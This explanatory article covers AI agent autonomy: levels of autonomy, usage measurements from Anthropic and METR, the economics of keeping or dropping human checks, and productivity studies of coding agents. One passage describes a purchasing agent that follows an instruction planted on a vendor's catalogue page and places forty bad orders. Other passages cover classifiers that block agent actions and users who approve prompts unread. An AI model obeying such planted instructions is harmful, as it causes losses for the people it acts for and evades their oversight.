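# AI autonomy: the trade-off between productivity and risk, and the effect of competition

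## What is AI autonomy, and how much do AI systems have?

AI autonomy is the extent to which an artificial intelligence system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Some systems, called assistive AI, only advise or draft, and a person takes every action. Others act once a person has approved the action, and others act alone. Autonomy became more important in practice with the arrival of AI agents, which have tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. If an assistive program misreads a contract, it produces a bad memo, whereas an agent may email the other side before anyone catches the mistake.

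Two parties usually decide how much autonomy to give an AI system. The developer, the company that builds the model or agent, chooses its default settings. The deployer, the firm or person that uses it, can often change these to give it more or less autonomy.

Capability, unlike autonomy, is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unsupervised. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, but an agent whose only tool is a calculator could have a great deal if it worked through sums all day with nobody watching. In practice the two tend to rise together, since few people hand a job to a system that keeps failing at it, and this makes them easy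 to confuse.

### One bug, five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang sort agents into five levels according to the role that remains for the user. They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps with a research report. A smaller example is a programmer who has to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers sales tax twice.

At the lowest level she is an *operator*. She reads the complaints, decides where in the code to look and plans the repair. The agent may complete a line or explain an unfamiliar function when she asks, but it takes no action without her approval. This suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who are still learning a skill.

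As a *collaborator*, she shares the job with the agent. It drafts a plan and she edits it. It might write a test that reproduces the double charge while she studies the tax rules. She can watch it work and take over any part of the job.

As a *consultant*, she hands the lead to the agent. It plans and writes the fix, and asks her for knowledge and preferences, such as whether the fix should also cover old orders and whether the shop wants to refund people automatically. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may no longer be able to edit its work directly.

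An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as putting the new code on the live site. By then the agent has already picked a repair, and she says yes or no to it, whereas the agent would have asked a consultant an open question. One concern in the essay is that approvers lose interest and start to approve requests without checking them.

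At the top level she is an *observer*. The agent finds the fault, repairs it and releases the new version. She can read the activity logs, but her only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for using these agents in closed test environments, or where human intervention would make the result worse.

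AI systems that require human approval, meaning that a person must accept an action before the system carries it out, can have very different amounts of autonomy. An agent that must ask before each command has very little, while one that asks only before the final release has a great deal. A company could truthfully describe both as having a human in the loop.

The five levels leave out several dimensions of autonomy. An agent that works for three hours on a private copy of the shop's code can at worst waste an afternoon. An agent that spends one minute in the live payment database runs for less time but has wider access, and any wrong charges it makes are hard to reverse. It also matters who can stop the agent: the programmer at her desk, an administrator who is asleep, or no one until the job ends. The software engineer Osmani (2026) objects in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a single scale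 measures trust in one agent and leaves out the skill of running many at once. Any figure for how autonomous AI systems are will capture only some of these dimensions.

### What people let agents do

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and uses two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running one command) from the company's public API, through which other firms build products on Claude. The API records cover thousands of customers, but the researchers could not join separate calls into sessions.

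Researchers timed turns in Claude Code, where a turn begins when Claude starts to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

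More experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it carry out every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of this difference may reflect settings, since Claude Code then asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the default. Another part may arise because the heaviest users differ from the rest. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February were opening about five a day.

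The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction however they are overseen. The interruptions show that users were paying attention during those turns, but give little evidence of whether they were watching the other 91%.

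Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Requests for approval made up 11%.

The API sample gives a wider and mostly reassuring view. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, typically emails to customers, though in a sample of that size this is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67%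 on highly complex ones.

Claude produced the classifications behind these figures, including scores from 1 to 10 for the risk and autonomy of each action, because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Where they could check by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on what the records show. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, outside the records. Many of the riskiest actions appeared to be security tests. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and software is unusually easy to test and roll back, so the pattern may not carry over to medicine or finance.

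Anthropic concluded from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence was twofold. The length of the longest turns increased smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone drove the growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that capability alone does not determine how much autonomy models have. It is weaker evidence about how much more autonomy would be wise, because a success rate on programming tasks does not account for rare actions that do serious damage.

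Later figures suggest that people and companies have been giving AI systems more autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. On 14 August 2026, the company made automated review, instead of manual approval, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier now judges each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous; after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April with its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that sessions with an automated reviewer stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less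 often, and that this mode already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI.

AI systems may have the most autonomy inside the companies that develop them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development by September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

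### Why time horizons measure something else

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents are capable of. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

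p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. The horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, which occurs when log *t* = *a*/*b*.

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 and, as Anthropic noted in its study, estimated the model's time horizon at nearly five hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and an update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. In METR's report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast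 and getting harder to measure.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours and Claude Code's 45 minutes measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that people use about a sixth of the autonomy available. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human, while turn length is the time the agent spends working. If an agent takes forty minutes to fix a bug that would take a programmer five hours, the same work counts as five hours on METR's scale and forty minutes on Anthropic's. A faster model would shorten the turn without any loss of autonomy. The conditions also differ, since METR's agents work alone on self-contained tasks with no real-world consequences, while Claude Code's users interrupt, change their minds and answer questions. And at a 50% horizon the agent fails as often as it succeeds, which few deployers would accept for unsupervised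 work.

The horizons are also less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

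How well test results carry over to ordinary work matters more for the overhang. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with the lengths of task that OpenAI's and Google's systems managed inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models are particularly weak at judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. AI systems can probably still handle more autonomy than people grant them, at least in programming, but the benchmark exaggerates how much more.

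### Who decides, and who pays

Developers and deployers choose how much autonomy to give AI systems, and the economic concept of an externality helps explain why they might choose badly. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one making the decision. If an online shop lets its AI agent release code that nobody has reviewed, the shop saves a programmer's time, but customers and their banks bear much of the loss if the code leaks card details. A shop that counts only its own gains and losses may therefore grant the agent more autonomy than is good for everyone overall.

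An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing its own choice alone. Two rival shops might each prefer that they both review their agents' code, but neither resumes reviewing because the first to slow down would lose customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys open problems for economists, including how market forces shape the design and spread of agents.

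The first question is how much output greater autonomy adds and how much error and harm it causes. The second is whether competition, between developers or between the firms that use their products, leads them to grant AI systems more autonomy than they would if they bore all the consequences and could decide together.

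## Why would an AI system produce more when it acts without approval?

An AI system that needs approval for each action can work only as fast as someone approves its actions. If a programmer approves every command her coding agent runs, she has to notice each request, work out what the command would do, and answer, while the agent waits. A new version of the agent may run twice as fast, but her approvals take as long as before.

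### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computing, describes this kind of bottleneck. Suppose that better technology speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part now takes f/k. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

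speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If an AI system works for thirty minutes of a one-hour job and a person checks for the other thirty, f is one half. With an AI system ten times as fast, the job would take 33 minutes, a speedup of 1.8. With one a hundred times as fast, it would take just over 30 minutes, a speedup of 1.98. Even if the AI system finished instantly, the checking would still take thirty minutes, so output can at most double.

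Removing a 30-minute human check speeds up a job more as the AI system gets faster. If the AI system's own work takes 30 minutes, removing the check cuts the job from 60 minutes to 30, which makes it twice as fast. Once the AI system is ten times as fast, removing the check cuts the job from 33 minutes to 3, which makes it eleven times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows even if people check as well as before. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it may eventually be worth replacing the person with an AI system that is worse in most respects but much faster or cheaper.

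A deployer can also check an AI system's work less often rather than stop checking it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps and lets an AI system carry out several in a row before a person looks at the result. In the paper's example, the AI system could fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and a data scientist would read only the report. Adding a step to the chain doesn't add to her checking time, but it makes failure more likely because every step has to succeed. In the model, she has the AI system repeat the whole chain until the result is right.

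Suppose a task has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and each step succeeds with probability *q*. Checking every step takes 30/q minutes on average, and checking only the end takes 10/q³. Checking only the end is quicker if q is 95% (12 minutes against 32), but checking every step is quicker if q is 50% (60 minutes against 80). The two are equal at about 58%, so a small improvement around that point would be enough to remove two of the three checks. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may change little about how firms organise work until it crosses such a threshold. Their data on occupations fit the idea of chains, since the steps that people hand to AI tend to be next to each other. But the model assumes that the person checking always recognises a failed result and that a failed attempt only wastes time, whereas an agent can do more harm than that, for example by deleting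 data.

### One reviewer, many agents

Amdahl's law describes a single job, but a person can run several agents at once and turn to another while one works. If each agent works for twenty minutes and then needs four minutes of her attention, she can keep six busy and finish fifteen pieces of work an hour. A seventh would add nothing, because her time is already full. If the agents become twice as fast, she still approves fifteen pieces an hour but needs fewer agents to fill her time. Output rises only if she spends less time on each piece or lets some through without review.

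*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software: having agents write more patches does not increase the capacity to review them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the need for review. Experts judge the AI system's answers on a set of pilot tasks, and the organisation uses their judgments to set a threshold. Answers that pass it go out without further review, and tasks for which the system produces no such answer go to a person. The experts judge the pilot tasks only once, and the organisation can apply the threshold to any number of later tasks, provided that those tasks resemble the pilot.

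### The cost of waiting

The wait for approval is often far longer than the check itself. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, reports that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code, and that a change routinely waits more than 24 hours for a useful response. If an agent writes a change in forty minutes and the change then waits a day, writing it instantly would deliver it less than 3% sooner.

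How much such a delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Waiting a day matters little for a quarterly report but a great deal when a shop's website is down. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, a firm that keeps the overseer can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast its software becomes. That would be a crippling disadvantage against rivals that have no overseer. The same speed makes failures hard to stop. Gwern is not surprised that Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012, lost so much before anyone could intervene.

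The timing of a check also affects how disruptive it is. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that users of the agent OpenClaw did not mind checking its work before or after a run. They objected when it asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they could not answer. One user never saw the approval requests on the machine that ran the agent, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. A better-designed approval process could therefore save some of the time that autonomy saves.

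### Tools against agents

People argued about whether AI should act at all long before useful AI agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about dangerous AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. According to *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then presents the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action.

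*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person but only displays them, leaving the driver free to pick another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. Nearly all software keeps calculation separate from action, so he expected that very advanced AI could work the same way, and would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats this as a forecast, since Karnofsky also held that we should assume by default that such AI would work as a tool.

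Gwern replies that people will not leave AI systems as tools, partly for economic reasons. Approval takes time, and Gwern points out that people usually want a result rather than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be at her destination than have directions to it. The person may also come to limit how well the system performs. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, however, because the rules are fixed, the aim is clear and a lost game harms nobody.

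Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can learn by acting. A system that could only study a collection of random robot-arm movements would learn little about gripping, because hardly any of them would be successful grips. A system that controls the arm can try a movement, see what happens and adjust until it succeeds. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a similar loop in the wider economy, with AI systems that observe, act and learn from the results without waiting for people between rounds.

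This is a good argument for training AI systems by trial and error, but a weaker one for letting them act without approval once they are in use. AlphaGo could lose millions of games without harming anyone. A developer can likewise let a model practise on copies of real software and then sell it as an assistant that takes no actions. Much of what Gwern counts as agency also happens inside the machine, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on, and a system can do this without being allowed to take outside actions such as sending an email. The argument is strongest where a system can learn only by acting in the real world, as with how customers respond to a price, because having a person approve every trial limits how many trials the system gets.

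Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can do whatever a tool can do and more. The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Extra options can't hurt an agent that always picks the best one, but one that misjudges will sometimes act when it should only have advised. A bad action does harm at once, before anyone can reject it as they could bad advice. Whether an agent is better than a tool therefore depends on how much harm its errors do, and also on something the proof leaves out, which is how much work it takes to check that a particular agent knows when to hold back.

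Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. The same model can serve as an adviser or an agent, depending on the permissions people give it. But the growing use of coding agents that act without approval suggests that Gwern was right about what people would choose, at least in programming.

### When a check is worth its cost

A deployer can decide whether to keep a check by comparing its cost with the losses it prevents. Suppose that a check takes *t* minutes of a person whose time costs *w* per minute. The AI system's action is wrong with probability *p*, the check catches a share *c* of the errors, and an error that gets through costs *L*. Without the check, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss is p·(1 − c)·L, and the deployer also pays w·t. The check therefore saves p·c·L, and dropping it pays when:

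w·t > p·c·L

Suppose a check costs $10, the AI system errs 2% of the time, and the check catches 70% of the errors. If an error costs $500, the check prevents an expected loss of $7, so the deployer gains $3 per action by dropping it. If an error costs $5,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $70 and is well worth keeping. The check breaks even when an error costs about $714.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. Errors in some fields cost far more than in others, so no single level of confidence justifies skipping the check for every field. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows the same pattern in an environmental AI system that refers doubtful cases to a person. Referral was about 3% more expensive than full automation when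 a missed case cost 5 units, but 19% cheaper at 10 units and 78% cheaper at 100 units.

Better models lower p, which makes checks less worthwhile. But a deployer who trusts a model more is likely to give it wider access, such as a larger budget or the live payment system, and this raises L. With the same $10 check that catches 70% of errors, the two changes can cancel out:

| Model and access | Chance of error (p) | Loss per error (L) | Loss the check prevents | Better choice |
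|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, narrow access | 2% | $500 | $7 | Drop the check |
| Current model, wider access | 2% | $5,000 | $70 | Keep it |
| Better model, same wider access | 0.2% | $5,000 | $7 | Drop it |
| Better model, still wider access | 0.2% | $50,000 | $70 | Keep it |

A deployer who drops a check because the model has improved, and later widens the model's access, needs to redo the calculation. The loss from an error, L, can also be larger than it looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. An instruction on a vendor's catalogue page leads it to place forty bad orders, each within its authority. A deployer who assumed that an error could cost no more than the limit on one order would underestimate the loss by a factor of up to forty. The error rate, p, is also hard to measure once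 it is small. At 0.2%, a thousand actions contain only two errors on average, and both might be minor.

Besides requiring the reviewer's paid time, a check can delay everything else in the reviewer's queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this delay and finds that a draft that looks safe enough should get no review. As agents produce more work and the queue lengthens, the deployer should accept riskier drafts without a check.

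The value of c may be much lower than 70%. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fit a similar model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of cases alone and in 39.5% with the AI system's answers available, though each case took about a third less time. The AI system alone was fully correct in 36.8%. According to the fitted model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI system's errors and corrected fewer than half of those. One clinician's results are only an illustration, but if the $10 check caught 9% of errors, it would not pay for itself even when an error cost $5,000. A poor check can even do harm. In the environmental case study, referring cases to a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

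Monperrus argues that human review of routine code has already passed the break-even point. Reviewers cannot keep up with agents and tend to approve code that looks right and passes its tests, so review takes a lot of effort and catches few errors. Monperrus would have other agents review most changes and keep human approval for risky or legally regulated ones, where L is high. This is a position paper without new data, and Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may overlook the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code. Catalini and colleagues give that danger more weight and warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. The disagreement is largely about how many errors a human would catch after an automated reviewer had missed them, because only those errors are a reason to keep human review.

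The rule gives the best choice for the deployer, but not necessarily for everyone, because L includes only the deployer's own losses. The same problem arises inside a firm. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an employee who skips a check saves effort, while the employer bears much of the loss from any error. A better AI system can then make results worse, because employees who are poor at checking may stop doing the work themselves and pass on its answers unread.

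### When supervision stops paying

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes what happens on either side of the break-even point. It shows that if every piece of work needs some human act, human time remains the bottleneck however cheap computing becomes. In the chapter's example, AI systems were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. A person stays involved in each case because real cases vary more than test cases and someone has to be liable for mistakes. In terms of the rule, p is higher in a hospital than on a benchmark, and L is very high.

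Garicano also considers work that nobody yet does. Turning a messy need into a job for an AI system has a "packaging cost", which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. Firms create such jobs only if this cost is less than the value the AI system produces. Dropping a check can therefore create new work as well as speed up existing work. Suppose a task is worth $8 and an error would cost $100. No firm would give the task to an AI system if checking the result cost $10. If the firm skips the check and the chance of error is 2%, the task yields an average of $6 after losses from errors, so the firm might have it done thousands of times.

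In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Garicano said that productivity would rise only gradually while AI systems make enough mistakes to need supervision, and then make a "discrete jump" once they become autonomous. The break-even rule helps explain the jump. The chance of error may fall smoothly, but once it is low enough for the deployer to stop checking, the human time per task drops from several minutes to none. This happens at different times for different tasks. Garicano expects it early in customer support, where many questions are routine and the AI system can pass the exceptions to experts. He thinks the range of tasks an AI system can handle alone will keep growing.

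Output would then rise until the next slow step limited it. In Garicano's example from biotechnology, AI systems could propose any number of new proteins, but none would become a medicine until regulators approved it and doctors started to prescribe it.

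## How much more work gets done when AI systems get more autonomy?

Most studies of AI and productivity compare people who use AI with people who don't, which measures the effect of AI but not of autonomy. Measuring the effect of autonomy requires comparing AI systems that act alone with AI systems that a person directs. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the well-known experiments in writing, consulting, customer support and programming tested only tools that complete text or hold a conversation. Agents are newer, and almost everything known about their effect on output comes from programming, where each change to the code leaves a dated record.

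### From autocomplete to autonomous agents

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) made the largest comparison in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, with more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. An interactive agent edits files and runs tests while she watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent works on a whole task alone, then proposes a change that she must review and approve.

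Programmers often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so comparing their output before and after would exaggerate its effect. The researchers used a matched event study, which pairs each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt. Suppose a programmer first used an autonomous agent on 10 June 2025. Her match is someone who proposed a code change on 10 June 2024, had been about as active over the previous eleven weeks, and never visibly used any of the tools. Matches come from the previous year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. The researchers divide each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average, and the effect is the difference between the adopter's result and her match's. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

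The study's main measure of output is the commit, a saved set of changes with a short description. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%. Interactive agents added another 109% of the starting level, and autonomous agents a further 34%. The study's headline gains of 40%, 140% and 180% are the rounded running totals.

A programmer who made 100 commits without AI would make about 245 with autocomplete and interactive agents, and about 279 if she also used autonomous agents. The gain from autonomy itself is therefore about 14% over what she already produced with AI.

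### How much of the extra work gets finished

The gains shrink as code gets closer to being finished software:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Changes proposed for review | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
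| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The project figure is the number of different projects a programmer contributed to, whether or not she finished anything in them. Fixing a typo in a second project would double her count. A release, a numbered version published for people to use, is closer to a finished product.

In the paper's summary, a 180% gain in commits falls to 30% for releases, but the 30% excludes autonomous agents. The like-for-like gains, for autocomplete and interactive agents alone, are 145% in commits and 30% in releases. The researchers could not divide releases between a programmer and her agent, so they have no separate estimate of what autonomy adds. Total releases rose by 38% among people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent and were roughly unchanged among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. The two products do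 much the same job, so the difference probably comes from who used them or from noise, since releases are rare. It is still unclear whether autonomy itself leads to more finished software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that each stage requires, such as checking that files fit together or deciding that a version is ready. Their model is a more flexible version of the bottleneck in Amdahl's law. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of *A* while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by:

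(0.75·A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the numbers to fit the autocomplete results. The 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and the exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, no amount of one input can make up for the shortage, just as extra wheels are no use to a factory that has run out of car bodies. At 0.25, extra code is a poor substitute for human attention.

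Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts 54% more files (the measured increase was 51%) and, after four more stages, 9% more releases (the measured increase was 10%). Even an unlimited supply of code would raise files by at most 59% and releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is above that limit, so they probably help with later stages too, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. The model is deliberately simple and ignores that programmers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing.

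Autonomous agents raised the number of proposed changes by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits, because the agents write the proposals themselves. The bottleneck then moves to the people who review those changes. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends that firms move staff towards the later stages of merging, releasing and maintaining software.

App stores show a further gap between releasing software and having people use it. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers could not tell whether many of the extra apps were poor or users had no more attention to give.

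### What selection could do to the estimate

The figure for autonomous agents is the least reliable of the three because it has no comparison group. The researchers counted the commits in changes that the agent wrote, which were zero before adoption, and attributed any rise or fall in the programmer's own commits to interactive agents. If she gives the agent a bug that she would otherwise have fixed herself, the gain from autonomous agents looks too large and the gain from interactive ones too small. If the agent frees her to write more code of her own, both estimates are off in the opposite direction.

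Programmers may also adopt AI tools during busy periods, which would inflate the estimated gains. To check, the researchers repeated the matched study with two tools that have no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no clear lasting effect, but programmers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, made 23% more commits. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is best read as an upper limit on the bias. A bias that large would leave most of the 109% gain from interactive agents but little of the 34% gain from autonomous ones, although the two estimates come from different designs and may not share the same bias.

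The average also gives a lot of weight to people who rarely code. The least active quarter of adopters made about 0.3 commits a week before adopting them, so their 105% gain from autonomous agents amounts to one extra commit every three weeks. The most active quarter made about 20 a week and gained 7%, or 1.4 commits a week. Weighting each quarter by its usual output lowers the gain from autonomous agents from 34% to roughly 11%, and the gain from interactive agents from 109% to roughly 70%. With this weighting, moving from interactive to autonomous agents would raise total commits by only about 7%.

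Programmers also chose which tasks to hand over, and they probably started with small, self-contained ones. If so, the gain would be lower on the tasks they kept.

On the other hand, the 2025 figures may well understate what autonomy adds now, because everyone in the agent samples adopted their tools in 2025 and the agents available at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable. The effect of Claude Code, an interactive agent, rose from 140% in weeks 11 to 20 to 199% in weeks 21 to 30. Among early adopters, the rise coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

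### When a whole company or project gets agents

Cursor, an AI code editor, made its agent the default mode in February 2025. Because the company made the change rather than its users, studying the effects reduces one kind of selection bias. In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, the economist Suproteem Sarkar compared organisations that already used Cursor before it introduced the agent with organisations that did not use Cursor during the period. After the switch, the organisations using Cursor merged 39% more proposed changes than the trend in the other group would predict. Schulz summarises the study on Cursor's website in *The productivity impact of coding agents*.

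Merged changes are a better measure than lines of code because somebody has accepted them into the project. Their average size did not change significantly, so programmers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that they later reverted also did not change significantly, and the share that fixed bugs fell slightly. This is good evidence that agents did not cause many more obvious failures, but people revert only the mistakes they notice. The organisations had also chosen to use Cursor, and may have been improving their use of AI in other ways at the same time. The 39% measures the move from autocomplete and chat to an agent that people could still watch, which is a smaller increase in autonomy than letting it work alone.

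The same product had less encouraging results in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. For example, if adopters' output rose by 50% and that of similar projects rose by 10%, the design would attribute 40 percentage points to Cursor.

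Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, while the quality problems lasted. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and the code's complexity rose by 41%. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work.

The two Cursor studies could both be right. Half of the open-source projects had three contributors or fewer, so they probably had less review than a typical company. Some projects adopted Cursor before it had an agent, although He and colleagues found similar results when they separated earlier and later adopters. Sarkar's measures would miss a slow rise in complexity, because code can be hard to maintain without anyone wanting to revert it.

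*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) comes closest to testing what autonomy adds for people who already use AI. The study covers open-source projects that began receiving changes proposed by agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Before the agents arrived, 117 of these projects had used AI code editors and 401 had shown no sign of using them.

In the projects that were new to AI, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In the projects that already used AI editors, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Commits in these projects rose briefly around adoption, but by the sixth month they were about 35% below the level expected from the comparison group. Complexity rose by 35% in the projects new to AI and by 43% in the others. Warnings rose by 18% and 19% respectively, though the second increase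 was not statistically significant.

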